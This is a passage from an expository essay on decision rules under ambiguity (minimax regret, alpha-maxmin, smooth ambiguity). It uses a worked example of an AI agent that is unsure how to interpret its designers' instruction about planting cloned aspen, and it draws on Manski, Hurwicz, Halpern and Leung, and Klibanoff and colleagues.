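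If G and L are both positive, the agent neither leaves the forest alone nor commits fully. The share rises to 0.9998 if the possible gain is 10,000, and falls to 0.01 if the possible loss is 1,000. In exchange for this flexibility, the agent gives up the guarantee that Taylor wanted from maxmin. At a = 0.83 the forest is worth -1.67 under T2, so if the designers meant individuals, they would have been better off shutting the agent down.

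The same fraction appears in Charles Manski's work on public policy. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, considers a planner who must divide a population between an established treatment and a new one. The planner knows that the established treatment gives welfare W, but knows only that the new one gives something between a lower bound l and an upper bound u, with W in between. If the new treatment is better, regret can reach u - W times the share of people who don't get it. If it is worse, regret can reach W - l times the share who do. The largest regret is smallest when the share receiving the new treatment is

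(u - W)/(u - l).

With W = 0, u = 10 and l = -2, this is the forest agent's 10/12. In Manski's illustration, a school district is considering a summer programme to prepare pupils for high school. Pupils complete an average of 2.7 grades in four years without the programme, and could average anything from 0 to 4 with it, so the district should enrol (4 - 2.7)/4 of its pupils, or 32.5%.

Planners more often keep the established treatment until they have strong evidence for the new one. Manski objects that this treats adopting a bad innovation as a worse mistake than rejecting a good one, and he sees no intrinsic reason to do so. Bewley's inertia has the same asymmetry. The designers of an AI may have a reason for it that Manski's planner lacks, for instance if they can approve a plan later but can't undo it. But they could then account for irreversibility in L.

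Manski (2025) defends the rule in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, arguing that a choice with a small maximum regret is "uniformly near optimal". Whichever translation is right, the forest agent ends up within 1.67 of the best it could have done.

### More translations, and weights on them

When there are more than two translations, only the largest possible gain and the largest possible loss affect the share. Splitting "individual" into five similar definitions therefore does not change the share, as under maxmin. Suppose the agent adds a third translation, on which planting spoils a natural forest and the cloning plan is worth -20. The share falls to 10/(10 + 20), or one third, so adding one translation on which the plan does harm reduces the planting but does not stop it.

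This is a case of a general result proved by Anderson and Zachary. If a decision consists of choosing n quantities, and the costs or regrets are suitably well behaved, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the minimax choice. Their example is a 2015 report on how much generating capacity Britain should secure for the winter of 2019–20. The report considered 19 scenarios and used minimax regret to choose one number. The two most extreme scenarios fixed the answer at 47.8 gigawatts, and the other 17 could have changed without affecting it, as long as none became more extreme than those two. Planners had adopted the rule partly to avoid choosing probabilities, but Anderson and Zachary think much of that difficulty returns when planners decide which extreme scenarios to include. The forest agent has the same problem when it decides which translations to admit.

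The agent may also have some information about how plausible the translations are. For this case, Halpern and Leung's *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2018) describes a version of the rule that minimises the largest expected regret over a set of probability distributions. With p as the weight on T1, expected regret is 10p(1 - a) + 2(1 - p)a. At a = 0.83 this equals 1.67 for every p, because the regret is the same under both translations. The agent therefore chooses 0.83 if its range of weights includes values both above and below 1/6. If every weight is above 1/6, it plants everything in the plan, and if every weight is below 1/6, it plants nothing.

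Maxmin and minimax regret therefore agree on this plan whenever all the admissible weights favour the same action. With weights from 0.3 to 0.7, both lead to a = 1. With weights from 0.1 to 0.9, the maxmin agent does nothing and the regret-minimising agent puts 83% of its effort into cloning.

### Dividing, randomising or choosing outright

The meaning of the fraction depends on what the agent can do. In the simplest case, it can divide its plan. Manski illustrates this with an imaginary disease, x-pox, which kills everyone who goes untreated. Doctors have two treatments and know that exactly one works, but not which, and giving a patient both is fatal. A health agency that gives everyone the same treatment will save the whole community or nobody. If it gives each treatment to half the people, half will certainly survive. Maxmin also recommends an even split here, because the best achievable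 result, saving everyone, is the same whichever treatment works. The two rules differ in the forest example because the best achievable result is 10 under T1 and 0 under T2.

Dividing a plan may also be sensible when value does not rise in proportion to effort. In *The 2009 Lawrence R. Klein Lecture*, Manski shows that minimising the largest regret leads to a divided choice in a large class of such problems. Armstrong's logarithms are an example. If the agent adds a constant c to every score, takes logarithms and then minimises the largest regret, it chooses a = 10c/(12c + 20). When c = 5, this share is 0.63, whereas adding up the logarithms gave full commitment for the same c. The arbitrary constant still matters, but less, and the share approaches 0.83 as c grows.

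When a plan is all or nothing, the agent can still choose at random. Suppose it plants the whole hillside with probability 5/6 and otherwise leaves it alone. Its expected regret is again 1.67 under either translation, but if the designers meant stems, there is a one-in-six chance that its actual regret is 10. The agent must also commit to the result of the draw. If the draw goes against planting and the agent reapplies the rule, it faces the same two options as before and should draw again.

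With many separate plots, choosing at random and dividing the land give nearly the same result. If the agent drew separately for each of 10,000 plots, it would plant about 83% of them. Manski's planner assigns people to treatments this way. Manski reports that the idea is controversial because people who are alike in every observable respect get different treatments. He answers that they all had the same chance of each treatment beforehand, and that societies already accept this kind of equality in random tax audits and jury service.

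An agent that can neither divide nor randomise has to compare the two largest regrets. Planting the whole hillside has a largest regret of L, and leaving it alone has a largest regret of G, so the agent plants if G exceeds L. In the forest example, G is 10 and L is 2, so the agent plants. If the school district had to treat all its pupils alike, it would reject the programme that it would otherwise have given to a third of them, because the programme might gain 1.3 grades but might lose 2.7.

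With one plan and two translations, this test gives the same answer as expected value with equal weights. A doctor with one patient is in this position, whereas a health agency can divide its patients among treatments. The doctor may still find a single treatment that is a compromise. In Manski's calculations for drug doses, a doctor who minimises the largest regret sometimes prescribes a dose no trial has tested.

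Whether the agent can divide its effort also depends on how much it decides at once. Anderson and Zachary give an example that amounts to two separate plans, each worth +4 under T1 and -3 under T2. If the agent considers each plan separately, it carries out both, because skipping a plan has a largest regret of 4 and doing it has a largest regret of 3. If it considers them together, it carries out only one, because the largest regret is 8 for doing neither, 6 for doing both and 4 for doing just one. With a hundred such plans, it would carry out all of them if it considered each separately, but only 57, close to the fraction 4/7, if it considered them together.

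Sometimes the parts of a plan affect one another, and dividing it achieves nothing. Manski's example is climate policy. A government can set different rules for different emitters, but all the emissions enter one atmosphere. The forest agent would have a similar problem if cloned aspen spread through its roots from the planted plots to the rest.

### How an unchosen option can change the choice

An option's regret depends on the other options available, because it is measured against the best of them. Suppose the agent has two options, to carry out the whole cloning plan or to leave the forest alone. It then learns of a third, clearing the existing clonal groves and sowing mixed seed, which is worth -20 under T1 and +15 under T2.

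| Option | Value under T1 | Value under T2 | Largest regret, first two options only | Largest regret, all three options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning plan | 10 | -2 | 2 | 17 |
| Status quo | 0 | 0 | 10 | 15 |
| Clear and sow | -20 | 15 | not available | 30 |

With two options, the agent plants the aspen. Adding the new job as a third option makes it leave the forest alone, even though it does not choose the new job. The new job raises the best value under T2 from 0 to 15, which adds 15 to the regret of both original options under T2. The status quo's largest regret is now 15 under T2, instead of 10 under T1, and planting the aspen has a regret of 17 under T2. The agent therefore gives up 10 under T1 to avoid losing 2 under T2.

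If the agent could divide its effort, it would put 64% into cloning and 36% into clearing and sowing, and its largest regret would be 10.9. The new option would then change the result because the agent uses it, which is less strange.

Halpern and Leung give another example. A delivery robot carrying 1,000 cupcakes has fallen downstairs and broken either one or ten of them. Carrying on is worth 10,000 if one is broken and -10,000 if ten are. Going back is worth 0. Opening the box to count reduces the value of the outcome by 4,999 but lets the robot choose correctly afterwards, so checking is worth 5,001 if one is broken and -4,999 if ten are. The largest regrets are 10,000 for carrying on, 10,000 for going back and 4,999 for checking, so the robot checks. If it can also take a gamble worth 20,000 if one is broken and -20,000 if ten are, the largest regret of checking rises to 14,999 while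 that of carrying on stays at 10,000. The robot then carries on without checking or taking the gamble.

In both examples, minimax regret violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding an option should not change the ranking of the others. The statistician Herman Chernoff made this objection in 1954. Binmore (2015), in *A minimal extension of Bayesian decision theory*, calls minimax regret "a non-starter for a theory of rational decision" for the same reason.

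Anderson and Zachary show that such reversals are easy to produce. They prove that adding a suitable extra option can give the minimax regret choice to any option that is strictly the best under at least one scenario. The extra option has to be far better than everything else in that scenario and as bad as the worst existing result in all the others. This raises the regret of every existing option in the scenario where the favoured one is the best of them. The clear-and-sow job favours the status quo, which is the best of the original options under T2, in much the same way.

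One concern about minimax regret is that a firm bidding for public contracts could submit a project it does not expect to win in order to help another one. Britain's electricity system operator uses minimax regret as part of its process for choosing network projects. An agent that uses the rule and accepts suggestions from outsiders could be manipulated in the same way.

The problem is hard to remove by changing the formula. Anderson and Zachary prove that if a planner has at least three options and minimises any continuous, non-decreasing function of the regrets, the ranking can be independent of irrelevant alternatives only if it is equivalent to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. As a partial remedy, they suggest measuring each option against the median result in each scenario instead of the best, which limits the influence of one extreme option. This would not help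 the forest agent, which would still choose the cloning plan when there are two options and the status quo when there are three.

Comparing options in pairs can also lead an agent round in a circle. Suppose that three plans have the following values under three translations:

- Plan A: 3, 2 and 1
- Plan B: 1, 3 and 2
- Plan C: 2, 1 and 3

If only A and B are available, A has a largest regret of 1 and B has a largest regret of 2, so the agent prefers A. By the same reasoning, it prefers B to C and C to A. An agent that met these choices one after another could be exploited in the way that Bewley's inertia prevents. Such a cycle can't occur with only two translations, because the rule then ranks any pair of whole options by the sum of their two values.

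Manski does not think this should worry decision makers, because they face one actual set of options and want to choose reasonably from it. Consistency with what they would have chosen from other, hypothetical sets does not improve the result. In his view, any rule that never selects a dominated option should count as rational, and expected utility has no special status.

Savage had a different defence based on his idea of a group. If a new option would greatly benefit some members, they give up more by accepting the old compromise, so it is reasonable for the group to look for another. This explains why the balance should shift towards T2 when the clear-and-sow job appears. It is a less convincing reason for choosing the status quo, which forgoes the entire gain of 15 available under T2.

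Manski's argument is strongest when someone else has fixed the options, as when a doctor chooses among licensed treatments. An agent that plans for itself generates its options by searching, and a longer search may turn up an extravagant plan that changes its choice between two ordinary ones. Designers who wanted to use minimax regret would therefore need to decide which options count towards the best available value, as well as which translations to admit.

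### The axioms that separate regret from maxmin

John Milnor began the axiomatic study of these rules in *Games Against Nature* (1951; final version 1954). Maxmin satisfies the independence of irrelevant alternatives, since an option's worst value stays the same whatever else is available. Minimax regret violates this condition but satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which Gilboa and Schmeidler had to weaken to obtain maxmin.

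In the forest example, suppose the agent chooses between the whole cloning plan and the status quo, but a fair coin flip then determines whether it carries out its choice or instead thins the clonal groves, a job worth -2 under T1 and +10 under T2. Choosing the cloning plan now has an expected value of 4 under both translations, while choosing the status quo has an expected value of -1 under T1 and 5 under T2. The coin flip switches a maxmin agent's preference from the status quo to the cloning plan, because the plan's worst expected value is now 4, compared with -1 for the status quo. Under minimax regret, the agent prefers the cloning plan with or without the coin flip. The plan's largest regret falls from 2 to 1 and the status quo's from 10 to 5, because the thinning job contributes equally to both options and cancels when they are compared.

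This works only if the coin applies to every option on the menu, so Halpern and Leung state the axiom for whole menus. If every option on a menu is mixed with h in the same proportion, an agent prefers f to g on the original menu exactly when it prefers f's mixture to g's mixture on the new menu.

Stoye (2011) compares several rules from statistical decision theory using a common set of axioms and finds that von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence is the axiom that selects minimax regret over maxmin. He also finds that certainty-independence, the weaker axiom in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem, is not crucial for characterising Wald's maxmin rule. Expected utility satisfies both von Neumann and Morgenstern's axiom and the independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it requires the agent to settle on a single probability distribution. An agent that avoids this by following maxmin or minimax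 regret has to give up one of the two axioms.

These characterisations also need some overlap between the payoffs possible in different states. Puppe and Schlag (2006) show that Milnor's axioms still lead to maxmin when the ranges overlap. But if the payoffs in some states are always lower than in all the others, a decision maker can satisfy the axioms while ignoring those bad states. They find that minimax regret depends on overlap in a similar way. The axioms would therefore not guarantee that an agent takes a translation into account if it scores every option far lower under that translation than under the rest.

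Even so, minimax regret can lead to a choice that no probabilities would support. Anderson and Zachary describe three indivisible options whose costs in three scenarios are (4, 3, 3), (0, 5, 2) and (5, 0, 0). The lowest cost in each scenario is 0, so the costs are also the regrets. The first option has the smallest maximum regret, 4, but whatever the probabilities of the scenarios, one of the other two has a lower expected cost. Tossing a coin between those two would cost 2.5, 2.5 and 1 on average, less than the first option in every scenario. This problem does not arise in the forest example, where effort is divisible. A share of 0.83 is one of the best choices for an expected-value maximiser whose weight on T1 is exactly 1/6, because every share has the same expected value at that weight.

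### Weighted regret

So far, every translation in the candidate set has counted in full, and the rest have been ignored. Halpern and Leung instead give each probability distribution in the set a weight between 0 and 1, with at least one distribution at 1, and multiply its expected regret by that weight. The agent then minimises the largest weighted expected regret. This is the same as ordinary minimax regret when every weight is 1, and the same as expected utility maximisation when all but one are 0.

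Suppose translation T2 has a weight of 1 and translation T1 a weight of w. The agent chooses a so that 10w(1 - a) equals 2a, which gives a = 10w/(10w + 2). This share is 0.83 when w is 1, 0.71 when w is 0.5 and 0.33 when w is 0.1. The agent adjusts its cloning effort gradually as w changes, whereas an expected-value maximiser would switch from no cloning to full cloning at a single value of w.

The weights also limit the influence of far-fetched translations. If the agent allows for a translation on which cloning loses 1,000, the ordinary rule cuts the agent's effort to 1%. With a weight of 0.01 on that translation and 1 on T1, the loss counts as 10 and the agent puts in half its effort. The weighted rule still satisfies the independence axiom for menus, and its rankings still depend on the options available.

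These weights need not add up to 1, so an agent could give a weight of 1 to every member of an infinite set, which probabilities do not allow. Choosing the weights still takes judgement. Halpern and Leung start every hypothesis at 1 when there is no reason to favour any of them, and lower the weights of those that predict new observations badly. If T1 and T2 predict the same observations, both weights stay at 1 and the agent follows the ordinary minimax regret rule.

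## Alpha-maxmin: mixing the worst and the best translation

Maxmin ignores everything about an option except its worst value. Alpha-maxmin also takes account of its best value. An option's score is

α × (its worst value) + (1 - α) × (its best value),

where α is a number from 0 to 1 that stays the same for every option. If α is 1, the rule is maxmin. If α is 0, the agent picks the option with the best possible result and ignores what might go wrong.

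### Hurwicz's criterion

The economist Leonid Hurwicz, who later shared a Nobel prize for work on mechanism design, proposed the rule in a three-page discussion paper in February 1951. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, a post on the philosophy blog M-Phi, recounts its history. Hurwicz had in mind decisions where the evidence is too sparse to support any probabilities, so he used the worst and best values over all possible states. Later economists applied the formula to a set of probability distributions. An act f then scores

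α min E_P[u(f)] + (1 - α) max E_P[u(f)],

where P ranges over the set. Hurwicz's version is the case in which the set contains every distribution.

The rule is appealing partly because people do not always avoid ambiguity. Hill (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty Aversion*, recalls a version of Ellsberg's two-urn problem with ten colours. One urn holds the colours in equal numbers, and the other holds them in unknown proportions. Ellsberg noted that many people would rather bet on a given colour from the unknown urn. If winning is worth 1 and any mix of colours is possible, a bet on the unknown urn scores 1 - α, however many colours there are. A bet on the known urn scores 0.5 with two colours and 0.1 with ten. Someone whose α is between 0.5 and 0.9 would therefore choose the known urn with two colours and the unknown urn with ten. A maxmin agent would choose the known urn both times.

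### All or nothing in the forest

In the forest example, putting a share a of the effort into cloning has a worst value of -2a and a best value of 10a. If the agent allows every weighting of the translations, the score is

a[10(1 - α) - 2α] = a(10 - 12α).

The agent commits all its effort if α is below 10/12 (about 0.83) and none if α is above it. For any plan that gains G under one translation and loses L under the other, the cutoff is G/(G + L). This means the agent acts when G/L exceeds α/(1 - α), so α determines how large the possible gain must be relative to the possible loss.

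| α | Gain required per unit of possible loss | Share of effort in cloning | Average regret, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | more than 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | more than 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | more than 9 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | no gain is enough | 0 | 5 |

The cutoff of 0.83 is also the share of effort that minimises the largest regret. Under minimax regret, the agent chooses a so that (1 - a)G equals aL. Under alpha-maxmin, it compares (1 - α)G with αL, the same expressions with α in place of a. But α is fixed, so the agent cannot make them equal by changing its effort. Doubling the effort doubles both the best and the worst value, so if a little cloning has a positive score, more cloning has a higher one.

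For this plan, the score equals the expected value with a weight of 1 - α on T1. But α is not the probability of either translation, because which translation is favourable depends on the plan. With α = 0.8, the cloning plan scores 0.4, and so does thinning the clonal groves, which is worth -2 under T1 and +10 under T2. An expected-value maximiser with a weight of 0.2 on T1 would value cloning at 0.4 and thinning at 7.6.

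Narrowing the range of weights makes the agent more willing to act. If the weight on T1 is between 0.1 and 0.9, the plan's expected value is between -0.8 and 8.8, and the cutoff for α rises to 0.92. If the weight is between 0.3 and 0.7, even the worst expected value is positive, so the agent plants at every value of α.

Any α below 1 also lets a far-fetched translation push the agent into acting. If the agent admits a translation on which the cloning plan is worth 10,000, the plan scores about 98 even with α = 0.99. Maxmin has the opposite weakness, since one far-fetched translation can stop the agent from acting.

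### Translations between the extremes

Suppose the agent has ten translations. The cloning plan is worth +10 under one, -2 under another and +8 under the remaining eight. The agent then learns more about aspen and lowers the plan's value under those eight from +8 to -1.5. With equal weights, the plan's expected value falls from 7.2 to -0.4, but its alpha-maxmin score is still 10 - 12α. Its maxmin and minimax regret scores don't change here either, because they also depend only on the extremes.

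Hurwicz had an argument for ignoring the middle. He proved that a decision maker must judge options by their best and worst values alone if its preferences meet four conditions, which the M-Phi post states in simplified form:

- They are reflexive and transitive.
- An option that is at least as good in every state ranks at least as high, and one that is better in every state ranks higher.
- Relabelling the states makes no difference.
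- If neither of two options distinguishes between two states, merging those states does not affect how the options compare.

The proof is short for three translations. Suppose one plan is worth (-2, -2, 10) under them and another is worth (10, 10, -2). Each plan is worth the same under the first two translations, so the agent can merge them. The plans are then worth (-2, 10) and (10, -2), which differ only in their labels, so the agent must be indifferent between them. Relabelling the second original plan gives (-2, 10, 10), so the agent is also indifferent between (-2, -2, 10), which is good under one translation, and (-2, 10, 10), which is good under two. A plan worth (-2, x, 10), with x anywhere between -2 and 10, ranks between these two, so x cannot matter.

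Hurwicz later refined the result with Kenneth Arrow in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance* (Arrow and Hurwicz 1977, online 2011). The M-Phi post points out that the conditions come close to contradicting each other. Most people would also want an option to rank higher if it is better in one state and worse in none. By that standard, the plan worth -2, 10 and 10 beats the plan worth -2, -2 and 10, but the four conditions require indifference between them.

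The merging condition also protects the agent from an arbitrary count of translations, so splitting "individual" into five similar definitions changes nothing. An agent that treats all translations alike cannot both have this protection and care how many translations favour a plan.

The agent can compromise by restricting the weights. Suppose it spreads half of the weight equally over the ten translations and allows any distribution of the other half. A plan's score is then half its equal-weights average plus half its Hurwicz score. With α = 0.9, revising the eight middle values lowers the plan's score from 3.2 to -0.6, and the agent drops the plan. The number of translations matters again, though less than it does for expected value.

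### Why a hedge can score badly

Maxmin rewards hedging because the worst value of a mixture is never below the average of the worst values of its parts. But the best value of a mixture is never above the average of the best values of its parts, because the parts may do best under different translations. The worst-case term is therefore concave and the best-case term is convex, and α determines how much each counts.

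If the agent splits its effort equally between cloning and thinning, it gets 4 under both translations. Either job alone scores 10 - 12α, so the agent hedges only if α is above 0.5. Below that, it puts all its effort into one job, and is indifferent between the two.

With a third translation, the agent may not hedge even when α is close to 1. Suppose T3 counts the area under tree canopy. One job adds 10 to T1, another adds 10 to T2, and neither affects anything else. Either job alone scores 10(1 - α). Dividing the effort equally gives 5, 5 and 0, which scores 5(1 - α). The agent therefore prefers to do only one job for every α below 1. Minimax regret and Armstrong's sum of logarithms both lead to the even split.

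### Separating alpha from the set of weights

Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms allow us to infer a maxmin agent's set of distributions from its choices. For decades nobody had a comparable result for alpha-maxmin in general. Paolo Ghirardato, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci published a set of axioms in 2004, but other economists later showed that, with finitely many states, these axioms allow only α = 1, α = 0 or ordinary expected utility.

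One difficulty is that different values of α can produce the same choices. Suppose the forest agent allows weights on T1 from 0.5 - d to 0.5 + d. An option worth x under T1 and y under T2 then scores

(x + y)/2 - (2α - 1)d|x - y|.

The agent's choices depend on α and d only through the product (2α - 1)d. A maxmin agent (α = 1) with weights from 0.3 to 0.7 has d = 0.2, so its product is 0.2. An agent with α = 0.7 and weights from 0 to 1 has d = 0.5 and the same product, so the two agents always make the same choices. An observer therefore cannot tell from an agent's choices whether it is very cautious about a narrow range of weights or mildly cautious about a wide one.

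*Objective rationality foundations for (dynamic) α-MEU* (Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq, 2021) describes what can be inferred in general from an agent's choices. They show whether α is above or below one half, but they may fit many values of α, each with its own set of distributions. Two agents that choose alike today may choose differently after updating their sets on the same evidence.

Frick and colleagues solve this by observing both of the rankings that Gilboa and colleagues defined, the unanimity ranking, which covers only uncontroversial comparisons, and the complete ranking. They use the unanimity ranking to compare options with sure outcomes. They call f more secure than g if f ranks at least as high as every sure outcome that g matches or beats. They say f has more potential than g if every sure outcome that ranks at least as high as f also ranks at least as high as g. Their main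 axiom, which replaces Caution, requires the decision maker to choose f over g when f is more secure and has more potential. With standard axioms for each ranking, the complete ranking must follow alpha-maxmin. The unanimity ranking determines the set of distributions, and the complete ranking then determines α, unless the set has only one member.

Klibanoff, Mukerji and colleagues (2022), in *Foundations of ambiguity models under symmetry*, identify the distributions a decision maker takes seriously from bets on long-run frequencies in an endless series of similar trials, such as how often a coin lands heads. They give axioms for both alpha-maxmin and smooth ambiguity in one framework. Their method is hard to apply to the forest agent, because the designers' meaning of "tree" is a single fact and has no long-run frequency.

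Hartmann (2023), in *Strength of preference over complementary pairs axiomatizes alpha-MEU preferences*, works with ordinary choices alone and gives axioms for every α except one half. They concern complementary options, which give a constant result when mixed equally, as cloning and thinning do. An earlier version, *α-Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (Hartmann 2021), explains the method. Let I(f) be the alpha-maxmin score of f, and let -f be the option with every value reversed in sign. Then

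[αI(f) + (1 - α)I(-f)]/(2α - 1)

is the worst value of f. With α = 0.8 and every weighting allowed, the cloning plan scores 0.4 and its reverse, worth -10 and +2, scores -7.6. The formula gives (0.32 - 1.52)/0.6 = -2, as it should. Hartmann can therefore translate the known axioms for maxmin into axioms for alpha-maxmin. When α is one half, the formula divides by zero.

α appears explicitly in Hartmann's axioms, so they describe what an agent with a given α must do but not where α comes from. The values of α that fit a given set of choices form a closed interval. For the maxmin agent with weights from 0.3 to 0.7, this interval runs from 0.7 to 1.

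### Acting only when the best and worst cases agree

Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen, in *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst*, use the comparison of best and worst cases as a decision rule, called hope-and-prepare. An agent prefers option A to option B only if A's worst and best expected values are both at least as high as B's, and at least one is higher. If the two comparisons disagree, the agent has no preference.

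When the agent uses one set of weights throughout, the hope-and-prepare rule ranks more pairs of options than Bewley's unanimity rule. Suppose one plan is worth 4 under T1 and 1 under T2, and another is worth 0.5 under T1 and 3 under T2. Bewley's rule cannot rank them, because each is better under one translation. The hope-and-prepare rule selects the first plan, because both its worst value (1 against 0.5) and its best value (4 against 3) are higher.

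The extra decisiveness does not help the forest agent leave the status quo. The cloning plan has a higher best value than doing nothing but a lower worst value, so the rule does not rank the two. An agent that stays with the status quo by default plants nothing, and one without a default may choose any share of effort. An option beats a sure outcome under this rule only if its worst value is at least as high as the sure outcome's value. For the cloning plan to beat doing nothing, the lowest admissible weight on T1 must therefore be at least 1/6, which is essentially Bewley's condition.

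Bardier and colleagues also prove that if an agent completes the hope-and-prepare ranking while respecting continuity, certainty-independence and dominance, it must follow a form of alpha-maxmin. The value of α then settles exactly the cases where the best and worst comparisons disagree, including the cloning plan.

In this more general form, the agent can use one set of weights for the worst case and another, overlapping set for the best. Designers could use this to limit the influence of far-fetched best cases. If the forest agent allows every weighting for the worst value but only weights from 0.3 to 0.7 for the best, the plan's worst value is -2 and its best is 6.4, so the cutoff for α falls from 0.83 to 0.76.

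### Choosing alpha for a designed agent

Economists usually treat α as a fact about a person and infer it from their choices. An agent that hasn't been built yet has made no choices, so its designers need some other basis for choosing α.

The designers could base α on their own attitudes. Hill's method separates α from the set of distributions by offering people bets with stated ranges of probability. For example, an urn of 100 red and blue balls might hold at least 25 of each, with the colours of the other 50 unknown. If winning is worth 1 and losing 0, a bet on red scores 0.75 - 0.5α. A designer who values the bet the same as a 40% chance of winning has an α of 0.7. Hill interprets α as aversion to imprecision.

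It is not obvious that an attitude to ambiguity in bets on urns should determine how a machine handles an unclear instruction. The attitude may also be unstable. Bardier and colleagues cite experiments in which the same people avoid ambiguity in some problems and seek it in others, so the attitude designers settle on could depend on which bets they consider.

Another possibility is α = 0.5, which weights possible gains and losses equally. With two translations and every weighting allowed, this is expected value with equal weights, and it is just as much a convention. Hartmann's axioms also leave out this value.

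The exchange rate α/(1 - α) is a more practical way to choose α. Designers could decide how large a possible gain would justify a possible loss of 2. If their answer is 18, the exchange rate is 9 and α is 0.9. However, with two translations, the same answer also fits a maxmin agent with weights from 0.1 to 0.9. The designers would have to consider cases with three or more translations, such as the two jobs that each raise a different count, to find out whether they want an agent that hedges.

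The designers would also need to check what the losses already include. Manski saw no intrinsic reason to treat a bad innovation as worse than a missed good one, which is what an α above 0.5 does. If the designers' reason is that planting is hard to undo, and they have already increased the loss under T2 to reflect this, using a high α counts the same reason twice.

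## Smooth ambiguity: weighting translations and penalising spread

Alpha-maxmin counts only the best and worst translations, whereas the smooth ambiguity rule counts all of them. Under the smooth ambiguity rule, an option whose value varies between translations scores lower than one with the same average whose value doesn't vary.

### Two averages and a concave function

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed the rule for someone who considers several probability distributions and has a view about how plausible each one is. A manager might hear different chances of success from different experts, for example, and trust some experts more than others. The manager calculates the expected utility of an act f under each distribution π, applies an increasing function φ to each result, and averages with weights μ:

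V(f) = E_μ[φ(E_π[u(f)])].

For the forest agent, translations replace the distributions. The inner expectation is a plan's expected value under one translation, and μ is the set of weights on translations. As with maxmin, this assumes that the translations measure value on the same scale.

The rule reduces to expected value if φ is a straight line, but a concave φ makes the agent dislike spread. Suppose Ellsberg's urn B holds either 40 or 60 black balls out of 100, and the subject gives each possibility a weight of one half. A bet on black scores ½φ(0.4) + ½φ(0.6), and so does a bet on red. With a concave φ, this is less than φ(0.5), the score of either bet on urn A. The rule therefore reproduces Ellsberg's pattern with weights that add up to one.

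A working version of the paper, Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), derives the formula from three axioms:

- The person maximises expected utility, with a utility function u, when the odds are known.
- The person also maximises expected utility, with a possibly different function v, when betting on which distribution is the right one. The paper calls such bets second-order acts.
- The person values an ordinary act like a second-order act that pays, for each π, the sure amount the ordinary act would be worth if π were right.

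The function φ is then v(u⁻¹(x)), and it is concave exactly when the person is more cautious about bets on distributions than about bets with known odds. Klibanoff and colleagues imagine someone who guesses that an expert has a 20% chance of being the best informed. That person might reasonably trust this guess less than a stated 20% chance in a lottery, and act more cautiously when relying on the guess.

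### Separating belief from attitude

Klibanoff and colleagues present the model's main advantage as separating the weights μ, which describe the agent's beliefs, from φ, which describes its attitude to ambiguity. Under maxmin, a wider set of distributions could reflect poorer information, greater caution or both. Under the smooth rule, designers could in principle choose φ once, and the agent could use it across problems while its evidence changed only μ.

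The curvature of φ at x is -φ''(x)/φ'(x), which the paper calls the coefficient of ambiguity aversion. For φ(x) = -exp(-λx) with λ > 0, it equals λ everywhere. Klibanoff and colleagues prove that if adding the same amount to every utility never changes a preference, φ must be linear or exponential. An agent with an exponential φ therefore avoids the problem with Armstrong's logarithms, where the recommendation depended on an arbitrary constant c. Adding a constant to only one translation's utilities still matters, because it has the same effect as changing that translation's weight.

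People's attitude to ambiguity may not be constant. Ozbek (2026), in *Implicit Smooth Ambiguity*, cites an experiment by Aurélien Baillon and Laetitia Placido in which ambiguity aversion tended to fall as people became better off. Ozbek notes that such a change could come from beliefs, attitude or both, and develops choice tests to distinguish them. Designers do not have to copy this pattern, but they would need a reason other than convenience to choose a constant λ.

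### How much aspen to plant

Let p be the weight on T1, and let the cloning plan gain G under T1 and lose L under T2. With the exponential φ, effort a scores

-p exp(-λGa) - (1 - p) exp(λLa).

More effort improves the first term and worsens the second. The two effects balance when pG exp(-λGa) = (1 - p)L exp(λLa), and taking logarithms gives

a = ln[pG/((1 - p)L)] / [λ(G + L)].

If the result is below 0, the agent plants nothing, and if it is above 1, the agent commits fully. In the forest example with equal weights, a = ln(5)/(12λ).

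| λ | Share of effort a | Value under T1 | Value under T2 | Average regret, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 10 | -2 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 6.7 | -1.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 2.7 | -0.5 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 1.3 | -0.3 | 4.5 |

The share is positive exactly when pG exceeds (1 - p)L, which is also when the plan has a positive expected value. In this example, p must exceed 1/6. The value of λ affects how much the agent plants but not whether it plants, because a very small planting creates almost no spread, and its average gain outweighs the penalty. If effort can't be divided and the plan is all or nothing, the agent rejects it when λ is above about 0.34.

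The agent also adjusts its effort gradually as its weights change. With λ = 0.5, it puts in 4% of its effort when p is 0.2, 27% when p is 0.5 and 63% when p is 0.9. An expected-value maximiser would commit fully in all three cases.

As λ approaches 0, the agent's choices approach those of an expected-value maximiser. In this example, it commits fully when λ is below 0.13. As λ grows, the share shrinks towards 0, which is the maxmin choice when every weighting is allowed. Klibanoff and colleagues prove more generally that if one act has a higher worst expected utility than another, the agent prefers it once its ambiguity aversion is high enough. The worst case covers every distribution with a positive weight, however small.

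The smooth score also depends on the translations between the extremes. In the earlier example with ten translations, lowering the eight middle values did not affect the alpha-maxmin score. Under the smooth rule with equal weights and λ = 0.5, the same change cuts the agent's effort from 71% to zero.

### Large gains and unlikely losses

With an exponential φ, a larger possible gain can make the agent plant less. If λ = 0.5 and the gain under T1 rises from 10 to 10,000, the share planted falls from 0.27 to 0.0017. Planting that share is already worth 17 under T1, and φ(17) is so close to 0, φ's upper limit, that further gains hardly improve the score. If the designers meant stems, the agent forfeits more than 9,980. Under minimax regret, the same change makes the agent plant more.

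Unlikely losses have a strong effect too. Suppose the agent adds a translation on which cloning loses 1,000, gives it a weight of one in a million, and splits the remaining weight equally between T1 and T2. With λ = 0.5, its effort falls from 27% to 1.6%. An expected-value maximiser would still commit fully. A translation the agent considers extremely improbable can therefore bring it close to the paralysis of maxmin.

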